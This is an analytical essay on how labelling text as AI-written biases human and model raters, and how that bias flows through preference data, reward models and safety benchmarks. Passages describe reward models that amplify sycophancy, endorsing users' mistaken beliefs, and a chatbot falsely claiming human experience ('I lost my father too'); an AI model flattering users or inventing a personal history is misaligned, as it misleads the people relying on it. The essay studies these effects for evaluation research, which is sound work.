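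When raters supply evidence, whether a label effect is a bias depends on what the evidence is about. One of Coyne's examples is whether a chatbot has given the correct dose of a medicine. The correct dose is the same whoever names it, so a label effect here is a bias. Hiring more raters won't remove it. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, provided that each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent. If each of 101 raters is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if an AI label makes them so suspicious that each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time.

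The strongest objection is that the danger of bad advice depends partly on whether people believe it. A rater who scores the advice differently when it is labeled as AI-generated may be making a sound estimate of how many people would follow it. The team would need to know what readers do with such advice before calling the difference a bias.

Raters can also supply evidence about what a community thinks. Coyne puts offensiveness in this category, because no fact about it exists apart from people's standards. If the public finds a joke about a dead child worse when it comes from a machine, removing the label effect would make the data less accurate. But this is true only if the raters resemble the public. Reactions to AI labels vary with people's attitudes to AI and knowledge of it, and people who evaluate chatbots for a living are probably unusual in both.

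In the third role, raters have a right to decide. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give developers a reason to act, even if the developers disagree. A representative group might decide that chatbots should never say "I love you" to users, without having to prove that it does harm. A label effect could then reflect a legitimate view about how machines should behave, much as a society may forbid officials to do things it allows citizens to do.

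Most raters have no such authority, as Coyne recognises. Being hired does not give an individual annotator authority. A group of raters would have to be random or representative, and the developer would have to agree to be bound by its judgments, but companies commonly recruit whoever is available and drop people who disagree too often. A low score also doesn't show that a rater endorses a general rule. A rater who takes a point off the explanation of theft because an AI wrote it has not decided that AIs shouldn't discuss theft, and might well reject that rule if anybody proposed it.

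Developers seldom say which role they have in mind. OpenAI told its labellers to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne points out that labellers could read this as a request to apply company policy, their own judgment or community standards. Three labellers who read it differently may give the same apology different scores even though they agree about apologies. Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain why annotators often disagree, and recommends splitting the work by quality, with separate raters, instructions and checks for each.

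### What the question asks for

Raters can tell from a question's wording which role they are playing. Coyne gives sample wordings for each role, and three similar questions show how far each lets raters consider who or what wrote the response.

| Question | What it asks the rater for | How the author can affect the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this text harmful? | Unclear: policy, fact or opinion | Through readers' trust, but raters may also slip in blame |
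| Would most people find it offensive? | An estimate of other people's views | Only if the rater thinks most people care who wrote it |
| Should the system be able to say this? | A decision about the system | Directly, because the question is about a machine |

A rater could easily answer "no" to all three questions about a chatbot's claim that "I lost my father too". The sentence is not very harmful, most people might not be offended, and a system probably shouldn't say it. The first two answers favour the chatbot and the third counts against it, so a developer who asked only one question could conclude that the sentence is acceptable or that it isn't, depending on the question.

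The third question also can't be part of an ordinary test with swapped labels, because it makes no sense to ask whether "the system" should be able to say something after telling the rater that a person wrote it. Strict answers show what raters want from machines, but they don't show that raters are biased. To find out whether raters hold machines to a special standard, a team would have to ask a matching question about people, such as whether a human adviser should be allowed to say the same thing.

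No experiment appears to have compared label effects under these three wordings. Research on other rating tasks suggests that small changes in a questionnaire can change ratings. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which annotators decided whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of the tweets when the hate-speech question came first, and in 39.3% of the same tweets when it came second.

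Asking raters about other people's reactions instead of their own may make less difference than one would expect. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) asked annotators how offensive a post seemed to them and how offensive it could seem to anyone. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.857, and the researchers averaged them into one score. The correlation was lower for vulgar posts, at 0.696. A high correlation means that people ranked the posts similarly under both questions, but one question could still produce higher scores throughout.

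Some projects already separate questions that others combine. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, asked raters how harmful an image was to them, how harmful other people would find it, and why it might be harmful. Asking for reasons could help reveal whether raters objected to a response's content or to its AI authorship, although the reasons people give can also change with an AI label. In *ARIA Annotation*, a presentation by the US standards agency NIST, annotators first judge whether a conversation violated a guardrail (a limit on what the system may do) and then describe its content. Because the first question is about the system, authorship is a proper part of the judgment from the start.

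### The author and the user in the MLCommons guidelines

Safety benchmarks need raters to apply the same standard to many different systems, so their instructions tend to be more exact. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives a full set of instructions. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released version 0.5 as a trial and warned people not to use it to judge real systems. The annotators had three to five years of experience in safety work.

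The guidelines disclose at the start that the 2,000 responses annotators will read come "from a range of AI models used for chat". Annotators then judge only whether each response is "unsafe or not". An unsafe response is one that creates a risk of harm, increases the risk or makes the harm more severe. This definition does not depend on blame or malice, so an annotator who follows it should not excuse an insult because the chatbot meant nothing by it. Who wrote the response should affect the judgment only if it changes the risk.

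Vidgen and colleagues also told annotators to assume a user in North America or Western Europe who was using a general-purpose chat model as an assistant. This rules out, for example, a novelist using a specialised tool to write a villain's dialogue. The assumptions do not cover how much the user trusts the model or whether the user is likely to act on what it writes, so two careful annotators could still disagree about dangerous advice because they pictured different users.

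Other rules settle hard cases without reference to the author, which gave annotators little opportunity to express how they felt about machines that insult people or misdiagnose chest pain. A response is unsafe if any part of it is unsafe, but annotators should not mark a response unsafe just because they can't be certain it is safe. The benchmark's definitions also exclude some material. Demeaning somebody counts as unsafe only when it concerns a characteristic such as race, disability or religion. Body weight is not on the list, so comparing a woman to an overweight bulldog would probably pass. Bad medical advice belonged to a category that version 0.5 did not yet test.

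*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how much the assumed user matters. Its requests come in sets of three that concern the same task but have an innocent, ambiguous or malicious purpose. Four computer science students rated the severity of a model's responses from 0 to 3. On average, a student's score differed from the mean of the other three by 0.27 points for innocent requests, 0.26 for malicious ones and 0.56 for ambiguous ones. The students therefore disagreed about twice as much when they had to guess what the user wanted, though agreement on the other requests may have been easy because harmless answers and flat refusals both deserve a 0. Telling raters whom to imagine might reduce the disagreement over ambiguous requests.

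Developers can deal with false claims of human experience by writing a rule. Coyne describes how DeepMind researchers training the chatbot Sparrow in 2022 asked annotators whether responses broke particular rules, such as bans on threatening statements or financial advice. If a developer adds a rule that the assistant must not claim a human life, a rater who marks down "I lost my father too" is following instructions, while one who marks down the explanation of theft can't point to any rule that it breaks. The developer would also have to specify whether the rule applies when a user asks for a story told by a grieving son.

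Some published rules against posing as human don't help raters judge what a chatbot may claim about itself. When Vidgen and colleagues compared their categories with other lists, they noted that the acceptable-use policies for some AI models prohibit "misrepresenting outputs as coming from humans". Such policies govern the people who use a model, for example by forbidding a student to pass off a chatbot's essay as their own.

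### Asking raters to disregard the author

The simplest instruction would tell raters that an AI wrote the text and ask them to ignore that fact. No published experiment seems to have given this instruction to a random half of human raters and measured whether it reduced the label's effect on their ratings.

The closest test is in the *Online Appendix* to the experiments on creative writing. The team asked some of the 3,590 participants to judge a story's artistry and others to judge its "objective quality and coherence". They expected the AI label to matter less to the second group, but it lowered the story's appeal by about as much in both. This suggests that asking people to be objective isn't enough. However, the team did not tell participants to disregard the author, and everyone ultimately answered the same questions about appeal, so a more direct instruction might have worked better.

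Source labels can also skew judgments when the question has a definite answer. In *Label Over Logic?*, they did so when participants judged whether comments contained faulty reasoning, which does not depend on who wrote them. Some participants disbelieved the labels. They suspected that an AI had written comments labelled as human because the prose seemed too polished, or that a person had written comments labelled as AI because of typos and emotional language. An instruction to ignore the author would have to stop raters from relying on these guesses as well as on the label.

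Automated graders respond to a warning more readily, at least in one case. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tested language models that grade responses for biases, including a tendency to favour responses that appeal to authority. When the researchers named and described this bias in the instructions, the accuracy of one model, Gemma 4 26B, rose from 51.0% to 74.8%. However, this was a different bias, and the raters were models rather than people. People may also overcorrect after a warning, giving AI text higher scores than they think it deserves in order to be fair.

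A labelling team could test its own raters by having four groups rate the same responses, two with an AI label and two with a human label. One group in each pair would also read an instruction to disregard the author except where a claim depends on who makes it. If the label lowers scores by 0.4 points without the instruction and by 0.1 points with it, the instruction has reduced the label's effect by 0.3 points. Estimating that reduction takes about four times as many ratings as estimating a label effect of the same size, because it is a difference between two differences. The responses should include both the explanation of theft and "I lost my father too", to check that the instruction doesn't also make raters overlook the false claim in the second.

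## What a source effect does to preference labels, severity scores and benchmarks

If raters judge a text partly by its author and no instruction prevents it, the damage to the data depends on the kind of judgment a team collects. The same dislike of AI authorship can leave a set of pairwise preferences unaffected and still change the failure rate on a safety benchmark.

### When a penalty for AI authorship cancels

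The mother who asked about reading her daughter's messages received two responses. Response A called secret reading a breach of trust, and response B listed signs of danger that would justify it. Suppose A is slightly better. Raters will still disagree about the pair, so developers need a rule that turns the quality of two responses into the chance that a rater picks one of them. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response a score, S, and makes the chance of choosing A the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

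P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S(A) − S(B))))

Equal scores give a 50% chance of choosing A, a lead of 0.4 gives 59.9% and a lead of 2 gives 88.1%. The lead is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A, so the formula can use results from experiments that report odds.

Let Q be the score a response would get if raters did not care who wrote it. Now suppose they subtract a penalty, c, from anything they think an AI wrote. If they think an AI wrote both responses, the difference is

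S(A) − S(B) = (Q(A) − c) − (Q(B) − c) = Q(A) − Q(B)

The penalty cancels out, so if A is better by 0.4, it wins 59.9% of the time whether c is 0, 0.32 or 5. A reward model can't learn the penalty from these choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training on comparisons determines rewards only up to an additive constant, because it uses only the differences between scores.

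The penalty remains if a person wrote B and the raters know it, because then only A loses c. The Ethicist experiment suggests a value of 0.32 for c, since the log-odds of choosing GPT-4's advice over the columnist's fell by that much when Meincke and colleagues named the sources. A penalty of that size cuts A's lead from 0.4 to 0.08, so A wins only 52.0% of the time.

However, participants in that experiment saw both labels at once, so the 0.32 combines any penalty for GPT-4 with any bonus for a well-known ethicist. It may be too large for a comparison with an anonymous contractor. The 95% confidence interval also runs from 0.10 to 0.55, which would put A's share anywhere from 57.4% down to 46.3%, so the better response could lose more often than it wins.

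Cancellation also requires raters to hold the same belief about both responses. Garcia and colleagues found that agreement with a moral judgment was associated with its believed source, and a rater may guess a different source for each response in a pair. The annotators in *Too Good to Be Real?*, for example, had to guess which of two unlabelled answers looked more human. If such annotators guess correctly 70% of the time and take 0.32 off the answer they think is AI-generated, an AI answer that is better by 0.4 wins 56.6% of the time. That is closer to the 59.9% expected with no penalty than to the 52.0% expected if the penalty always fell on the AI answer, but some of the effect remains.

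Finally, raters have to pick one of the two responses. If the form lets them reject both, a constant penalty will make them do so more often.

### A penalty that depends on what the response says

Raters may not mind an AI explaining how to talk to a teenager, but resent it telling a mother that she would be betraying her daughter. This would be a source-by-content interaction. To include it, let M be 1 for a response that moralises and 0 for one that doesn't, and let d be the extra penalty for moralising by an AI. When raters attribute both responses to an AI,

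S(A) − S(B) = Q(A) − Q(B) − d × (M(A) − M(B))

The constant c cancels again, but d cancels only if both responses moralise equally. If d is 0.5 and only A moralises, A's lead of 0.4 becomes a deficit of 0.1, and A wins 47.5% of the time. Raters then choose the worse response more often than the better one, even though they know an AI wrote both.

| Comparison (A better by 0.4) | Difference in scores | A wins |
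|---|---|---|
| Two AI responses, constant penalty of 0.32 | 0.40 | 59.9% |
| AI response A against a human one, same penalty | 0.08 | 52.0% |
| Two AI responses, only A moralises | −0.10 | 47.5% |
| Moralising AI response A against a human one | −0.42 | 39.7% |

The 0.5 is an assumption, and it means raters would choose the plainer of two otherwise equal AI responses 62.2% of the time. Tastes of this size already appear in preference data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several public reward models. When only one response used lists or similar formatting, human annotators chose it 65.5% of the time.

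No experiment appears to have measured this interaction for moral advice. The nearest evidence concerns pictures. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* reports that persuasive images increased viewers' feeling that their freedom was under threat. The increase on the study's scale was 0.33 among people who took the image for a photograph, 0.60 among people who saw an AI label, and 0.68 among unlabelled viewers who suspected an AI or were unsure. That fits the idea that people resent persuasion more when it comes from a machine. But the estimates are imprecise enough to leave some doubt about the gap between 0.33 and 0.60, and disaster images are very different from written advice about a daughter's privacy.

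The interaction could also have the opposite effect. If raters expect machines to be cautious, they may reward moral warnings that they would find tiresome from a friend, and moralising responses would then win too many comparisons.

A team that collects only comparisons of AI responses can't tell whether a source effect influenced its preference data. Raters who dislike moralising from anyone would make the same choices as raters who dislike it only from an AI. To distinguish them, the team would have to show raters the same pairs labelled as human-written.

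### From raters' choices to the chatbot

A reward model receives only the text of a response, so one trained on these choices would give moralising a lower score no matter who wrote it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace how a bias caused by raters' state of mind could pass through training. They suspect that people who label distressing material for long periods come to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. Their argument also applies to other biases that push raters in a consistent direction, including one based on who wrote the response.

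In their example, a fifth of the labels come from raters in a distressed state, who choose the more supportive response 15 percentage points more often than they otherwise would. This raises that response's share of choices across the whole dataset from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels would not remove this shift. To fit the new share, the reward model has to score the supportive response 0.12 higher than the other response.

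The last step is training the chatbot, where a small difference in reward matters more if the penalty for drifting from the starting point is weaker. In theory, a reward difference of 0.12 multiplies the odds of producing the supportive response rather than the other by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. The odds rise by 13% when λ is 1 and more than triple when λ is 0.1.

A bias about authorship could be more widespread than one about distress, because nearly every rater knows the responses come from an AI. If all of them value moralising 0.5 less when it comes from an AI, the odds of response A relative to B fall by 39% with λ at 1, and by more than 99% with λ at 0.1. These figures assume that the reward model fits the choices perfectly and that the chatbot is trained to the theoretical optimum, neither of which happens in real training.

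Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue for this mechanism but have not measured it. The algebra follows from the Bradley-Terry model. The fifth of labels and the 15 points are illustrations, as is their suggestion that raters who share working conditions make correlated errors. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, 1,000 raters would supply about as much information as 48 independent ones, which would make a bias harder to measure but would not increase it. Their evidence of distress comes mainly from content moderators, not from people who rank responses. The pilot study they plan would test whether their measures of emotional style work on three versions of one open model, but it could not show that raters' distress caused the style.

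They also argue that routine checks would miss such a bias. Developers usually test a reward model by comparing its predictions with human choices that they held back from training. If those choices came from the same raters, we can conclude without an experiment that a reward model that has learned their bias will score better because of it.

Shapira and colleagues supply some of the missing measurements for a different bias, sycophancy, which is a chatbot's tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. They first consider pairs of responses in which one agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. They prove that if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model learns their choices perfectly, agreeing responses get a higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of raters choosing them, averaged over all such pairs, are above zero. The proof doesn't depend on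 what agreement means, so it also holds for moralising.

A few intense dislikes can outweigh many mild preferences because the average is taken over log-odds, not percentages. Suppose ten moralising responses are each compared with the same plain one. Raters choose nine of them 60% of the time, but choose the tenth, which scolds a widow, only 1% of the time. Overall, they choose the moralising response 54% of the time. Yet the average log-odds are −0.09, so moralising responses get a lower average reward than the plain one. Early in training, before the chatbot has moved far from its starting point, this would make it moralise less, even though raters usually preferred the moralising responses.

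The team then tested existing reward models. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers next used a reward model to pick the best of several responses from a chatbot. Giving it more responses to choose from made endorsement more common on the questions where it scored endorsements higher, and rarer on the rest.

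So a bias in the reward does change which answers a model gives. But Shapira and colleagues did not trace the bias in those reward models to the people who labelled their data. That link rests on the proofs and on earlier evidence that raters tend to prefer responses that match a user's beliefs.

Research on writing style also suggests that reward models can turn a slight preference in the labels into a strong one. In the comparisons that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one response contained jargon, annotators had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. The team then wrote new pairs that differed mainly in jargon and had people judge them. Reward models trained on the original data ranked more than half of these pairs differently from the human majority, generally because they favored jargon more than people did. The slight preference in the labels may not be the only cause,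 since jargon often accompanies other things that raters value, such as detail.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* finds that a few features that people can recognise and describe account for most of the preference signal in seven datasets. A developer could use a method like this to learn whether raters mark down moralising, but not whether they would also mark down a human author for it.

### How many labels would change

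An interaction of 0.5 changes 12.4% of choices in pairs like A and B, where the better response moralises and the other doesn't. If one pair in ten is like that, about 1.2% of all labels change. That is far less than the sixth to a third of labels that Wu had to corrupt to halve the reward signal. Even with 10% of labels swapped at random, a reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. A developer who watched overall accuracy would therefore see nothing unusual. The harm would fall almost entirely on moralising responses, where it could be large.

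The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing 30% of the labels nearly destroyed the reward signal when Wu chose the closest pairs, but left it largely intact when Wu chose the clearest ones. A source effect mostly changes choices on close pairs. The same 0.5 shift that lowers one response's chance of winning from 59.9% to 47.5% would lower the chance of a response that was ahead by 3 only from 95.3% to 92.4%. Unlike Wu's reversals, a source effect changes only some of the choices on close pairs, so the damage should be much milder.

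### Severity scores and failure rates

An absolute rating has no second response to cancel a penalty. Take a benchmark on which raters score responses for severity from 0 to 4, and anything above 2.5 counts as a failure. If the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1, the failure rate is 30.9%. (Real scores are usually whole numbers, so the curve is a simplification.)

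Knowing that an AI wrote the responses could lower the scores, if raters excuse machines because they lack malice, or raise them, if raters think a machine should not give such advice. A drop of 0.2 would cut the failure rate to 24.2%, and a rise of 0.2 would increase it to 38.2%. A shift of this size, a fifth of a standard deviation, is plausible because disclosure changed the gap in usefulness between GPT-4 and The Ethicist by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

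The same shift in the mean changes the failure rate by a larger proportion when failures are rare. If the mean is 0.5 instead of 2.0, only 2.3% of responses fail. Lowering the mean by 0.2 reduces that to 1.4%, and raising it by 0.2 increases it to 3.6%, an increase of more than half. Developers who have already removed most harmful output from a system work in this range.

### Rankings, human comparisons and pass marks

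If labeling responses as AI-generated moves every system's scores by the same amount, the ranking by average score stays the same, but the ranking by failure rate, which many benchmarks use, can change.

| System | Mean severity | Standard deviation | Failure rate | Failure rate after a rise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 1.0 | 30.9% | 38.2% |
| Second | 1.7 | 1.0 | 21.2% | 27.4% |
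| Third | 1.8 | 1.5 | 32.0% | 36.9% |

The second system stays safer than the first. The third starts with the highest failure rate, but the first has a higher one after the shift. The third system's scores are more spread out, with many very mild responses and many very bad ones. The first has more responses just below the threshold, so a small shift pushes more of them over. A ranking by failure rate holds up under a constant shift when the systems' scores have a similar spread, but it is much less reliable when one system is consistently mediocre and another is usually fine but occasionally terrible.

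The shift may also differ between systems. One chatbot might fail mostly by insulting people and another mostly by giving dangerous medical advice. If raters take 0.2 off a machine's insults and add 0.2 to its bad advice, two systems that should both get a 30.9% failure rate would get 24.2% and 38.2%. A benchmark could then rank one far above the other only because of how raters think about machines. Reporting results separately for each kind of harm would keep a single total from concealing this difference, but each result would still be skewed.

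Even a constant shift biases comparisons between AI systems and people, because it applies only to the AI's answers. If the chatbot's and people's answers to the same prompts both deserve a failure rate of 30.9%, a drop of 0.2 in severity scores for AI authorship would make the chatbot look clearly safer, and a rise would make it look clearly more dangerous.

Fixed pass marks have a similar weakness. A company that releases a model only if fewer than 30% of its responses fail would hold back the model at 30.9% and release it at 24.2%. Using the same raters every year would not help if they grew more tolerant of AI, because the company would record an improvement in safety without having changed the model.

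Majority votes don't solve this either, and they can magnify a small shift. If the label raises each rater's chance of calling a borderline response harmful from 50% to 58%, a majority of five raters will call it harmful about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 95% of the time.

### Compared with the choice of raters

Many things besides a source effect can change a verdict, including the choice of raters. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each scored the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues reported that 18.6% of the majority verdicts based on these scores flipped when they filtered out inconsistent raters.

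The headline figure of 18.6% looks too high to be the effect of filtering alone. The team repeatedly drew five raters for each request and judged the request harmful if most of their scores were above 50. When they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%. When they drew only from the less consistent half, it changed on 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two results, although only the first involves removing the less consistent raters.

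The consistent half of raters rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the inconsistent half. The overall average is about midway between the two, so dropping the inconsistent half raises the average score by roughly 6.6 points.

It is unclear whether the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues called raters inconsistent if their scores for requests on the same theme, such as self-harm, varied a lot relative to how much their scores varied overall. But Li and colleagues had deliberately written requests that ranged from innocent to dangerous. A rater who gave every request about self-harm a 90 would count as consistent, while one who distinguished a worried parent's question from a request for a method would not. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

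Their result still helps estimate how much a source effect could matter. A shift of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4 is equivalent to 5 points out of 100. If the number of changed verdicts is roughly proportional to the shift, 5 points would change about 13 of the 150 verdicts, or 9%, which is slightly less than the effect of dropping half the raters. An ordinary safety dataset should be less sensitive, because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline requests, with 64% coming from the three middle levels of their 11-level harm scale. Their raters also judged users' requests rather than AI responses, so the estimate relies on the study only for how sensitive verdicts are to a shift in scores. It is still unknown whether knowing a response's author would move scores by 5 points, and in which direction.

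## Hiding the source from human and automated graders

If instructions don't stop a response's source from affecting raters' judgments, researchers can try to hide the source. They call this blinding, but they use the term for three practices: hiding which model wrote a response, whether a person or an AI wrote it, or what they hope the study will show. Researchers can therefore fairly call a study blind even when its raters know that an AI wrote every response.

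### Three meanings of "blind"

Hiding which model wrote a response keeps raters from favouring a company they like or a system they have heard is the newest. Hiding the hypothesis keeps them from giving the researchers the result they seem to want. Neither prevents a label effect; preventing one requires hiding whether a person or an AI wrote the response.

Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, took unusual care to hide from graders both the hypothesis and which model produced each transcript. The team, mostly at Google, trained a chatbot to interview psychiatric patients and compared it with the same model before that training. Psychiatrists played the patients, and 15 other psychiatrists graded the transcripts, which were labeled only with random codes. The graders didn't know that the transcripts came in pairs about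 the same patient, and nobody graded both transcripts in a pair. The team also excluded psychiatrists who had published on AI in psychiatry within the past two years, in case they expected too much or too little of the AI. But it told the graders that they were comparing "two conversational clinical AI systems".

This matters little for the study's main question. The trained chatbot scored higher in 76.7% of the pairs, and a general dislike of AI interviewers should have lowered both scores. The absolute scores are less reliable. The trained chatbot averaged 3.04 out of 5 for clinical skill, where 3 means satisfactory. If the graders were even 0.05 points more lenient with a machine than with a colleague, they would have rated the same performance by a colleague below satisfactory.

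Hiding whether a person or an AI wrote the text is much less common. *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people evaluated language models for medical use. It defined blinding as keeping evaluators from knowing whether a model or a person had written a response. Only 41 studies (29%) reported doing this, 20 (14%) did not blind their evaluators, and 80 (56%) gave no information. Some of the 80 may have used blinding without mentioning it, so 29% is a minimum. But this kind of blinding means little when evaluators read only a chatbot's answers, because there are no human answers to mistake them for.

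Preference data have the same limitation, since annotators usually know or assume that every response comes from AI. Some raters also need to know the source, for instance to judge whether "I lost my father too" is honest.

### What raters infer without a label

Raters who see no label can still guess the source from the text. Readers of moral arguments identified the AI's work well above chance once they knew to look for it. In other kinds of writing, readers can't tell whether the source is an AI, but they still form suspicions, which can affect their ratings.

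In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) asked 4,600 people to judge whether a person or an AI had written short self-descriptions from Airbnb, a dating site and a site for freelancers. Half the descriptions in the main experiments were real, and half came from GPT-2 or GPT-3. Participants knew that the set was mixed, but they were right only 50 to 52% of the time. A bonus for accuracy didn't help, and neither did telling them after each guess whether they were right.

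However, participants agreed with one another in their guesses slightly more often than expected by chance, which suggests that they shared some mistaken ideas about AI writing.

| Feature of the description | Who readers tended to suspect | Who had more often written it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense or repetition | An AI | An AI |
| Grammatical mistakes | An AI | A person |
| Long words and unusual word pairs | An AI | A person |
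| First person, or talk of family | A person | Neither |

Each cue had a small effect. For example, grammatical mistakes raised the odds that a reader suspected an AI by about 5%, although descriptions with such mistakes had 15% lower odds of being AI-written. Readers also interpret cues differently between tasks. Garcia and colleagues' participants took misspellings in moral arguments as a sign of a person, whereas some of Jakesch and colleagues' participants thought that mistakes came from a poor AI. A team therefore can't assume that the cues it removes are the ones its own raters use.

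Telling people that the set was mixed also made them doubt the human texts. Participants called a description human in 53.8% of their judgments and showed some suspicion in the other 46.2%, which includes answers of "not sure". Jakesch and colleagues did not ask how good the descriptions were, so we can only infer how this suspicion affects ratings. But the experiment on Airbnb profiles that Mitrevska and colleagues describe suggests that it can lower trust.

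Suppose raters take 0.4 points off any text they suspect is AI-generated, and they suspect half of the AI's texts and half of the human ones. Both averages then fall by 0.2 points, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the absolute scores are too low. If raters can identify the source 71% of the time, as they did for davinci-003's moral arguments, the AI's texts lose an average of 0.28 points and the human ones 0.12. Removing the labels then reduces the AI's disadvantage from 0.4 points to about 0.17.

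Raters are easier to blind when they have no reason to think about AI. *The human-authorship halo* didn't mention AI in the task given to its unlabelled group, and Aharoni and colleagues didn't mention it until the rating was over. A labelling team that recruits people to improve a chatbot can't honestly avoid mentioning AI.

### What it costs to disguise a text

The mildest way to hide a text's source is to give all the texts the same format. Schmidgall and colleagues standardised line breaks, punctuation and headings, and removed the turn counters from their transcripts. This loses little relevant information when graders are assessing a medical interview, but in preference data, formatting is part of what raters judge. If a chatbot overuses lists and a team strips them out before rating, the team won't collect the preferences that could correct the overuse.

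Length is harder to match. The trained chatbot took a median of 60 turns to interview a patient, and the untrained one took eight. Shortening the long interviews would have removed many of the questions the chatbot had learned to ask, which the graders were supposed to assess. Schmidgall and colleagues kept the full interviews and checked whether the trained chatbot's advantage grew with the difference in length. The correlation was 0.18, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.43, so length may have mattered moderately or not at all.

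The psychiatrists who played the patients had an even stronger clue. Each talked to both chatbots about the same case, at least 48 hours apart, and one conversation was typically several times as long as the other. Many must have noticed that the two systems were different, even if they didn't know which was which. The researchers acknowledge that length could have given them a partial cue.

Rewriting can hide more, but it changes the text that raters are judging. When Garcia and colleagues disguised an AI's moral arguments, they also removed much of the reasoning. The problem would be worse for severity scores. Suppose the chatbot that blames heartburn for a man's chest pain adds, "I'm not a doctor, so please seek medical help if this continues." The sentence sounds like a chatbot, but it also makes the advice a little less dangerous. If an editor removes it to hide the source, raters might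 give a higher severity score because the warning is missing, not because of who they think wrote the advice.

A team can avoid editing by choosing responses that already look human. In three further experiments, Jakesch and colleagues had software predict which AI-written descriptions people would take for human, and drew a sample from the top fifth. Participants judged these to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for descriptions people had written. This overcorrected, because participants suspected the human-written descriptions more often than the selected AI ones. A benchmark made up of a chatbot's most human-looking responses also doesn't measure how the chatbot usually behaves, and it might leave out the most dangerous responses.

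### Asking raters what they guessed

A team can leave the texts unedited and ask raters who they think wrote them. It is safer to ask once, after all the ratings are in. Asking before the rating invites suspicion, and so does asking after each item, because raters will expect the question by the second one.

Even then, raters may name an AI simply because they disliked a response, so their guesses don't show whether the blinding failed.

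Raters' accuracy at identifying AI text isn't a sufficient check on blinding either. Jakesch and colleagues' participants did no better than chance, but they suspected AI authorship in nearly half of what they read. A team should report how often raters suspected an AI as well as how often they were right.

To avoid the problem, the team could have a separate group guess the source of each text, then test whether the texts this group takes for AI writing get lower ratings from people who were never asked about authorship. The raters' scores can't influence the guesses, but the quality of a text can affect both, since a clumsy argument may seem artificial to one group and deserve a low score from the other. The results are therefore weaker evidence than those from randomly assigned labels. The guesses do show which texts are likely to arouse suspicion, without making the raters themselves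 suspicious.

### False labels and debriefing

Withholding information from raters is different from telling them something false. Schmidgall and colleagues concealed their hypothesis from the graders but told them nothing untrue. An experiment with swapped labels has to deceive raters, because some of them must believe that a person wrote a machine's response or that a machine wrote a person's.

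University ethics boards approved this for both *The human-authorship halo* and *Label Over Logic?*. *Label Over Logic?* tested whether labels affect people's ability to spot bad reasoning. Each participant saw 32 comments on news stories, either all with the same label or all unlabeled. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, so the labels "human" and "AI" were both inaccurate. The researchers corrected this in a debriefing after the study.

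Debriefing works reasonably well for a half-hour survey about harmless comments, but less well for labelling work, where the same people may rate responses for months. Once they learn that some source labels were false, they have good reason to doubt later labels, even true ones. A team could save the swapped labels for a rater's last session. It could also warn raters when it hires them that some source labels may be wrong and ask for their consent. Warning them is more honest, but raters who distrust the labels will react to them less, so the experiment will underestimate the labels' effect.

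If a rater reads the heartburn advice under a doctor's name, researchers have to correct the name in the debriefing and also explain that the advice is dangerous, in case the rater remembers the advice but forgets the correction.

A team can measure the effect of disclosure without lying by telling only a random half of its raters that an AI wrote the responses. It needs false labels only to find out how raters would judge the same responses if they thought a person had written them.

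### Automated graders and literary style

Automated graders have no careers to protect or feelings to hurt, and a team can leave the author out of their prompts. But they were trained on human writing, including writing about AI, so they may reflect the same attitudes as human raters.

*The human-authorship halo* found that language models, like people, favor text labeled as human-written, and do so more strongly. The study used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one dull incident on a bus in dozens of ways, for example as a sonnet or in Cockney. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage, and 556 people and 13 language models then judged which of the two better matched the intended style.

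| How often they chose GPT-4's passage | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People chose GPT-4's passage 13.7 percentage points more often when the labels were swapped than when they were true, and models chose it 34.3 points more often. These differences are larger than the effect of disclosing the source, because swapping the labels moves the disadvantage of the AI label from one passage to the other. For people, the difference between no labels and true labels was 7.5 points, close to the 6.9 points in The Ethicist experiment.

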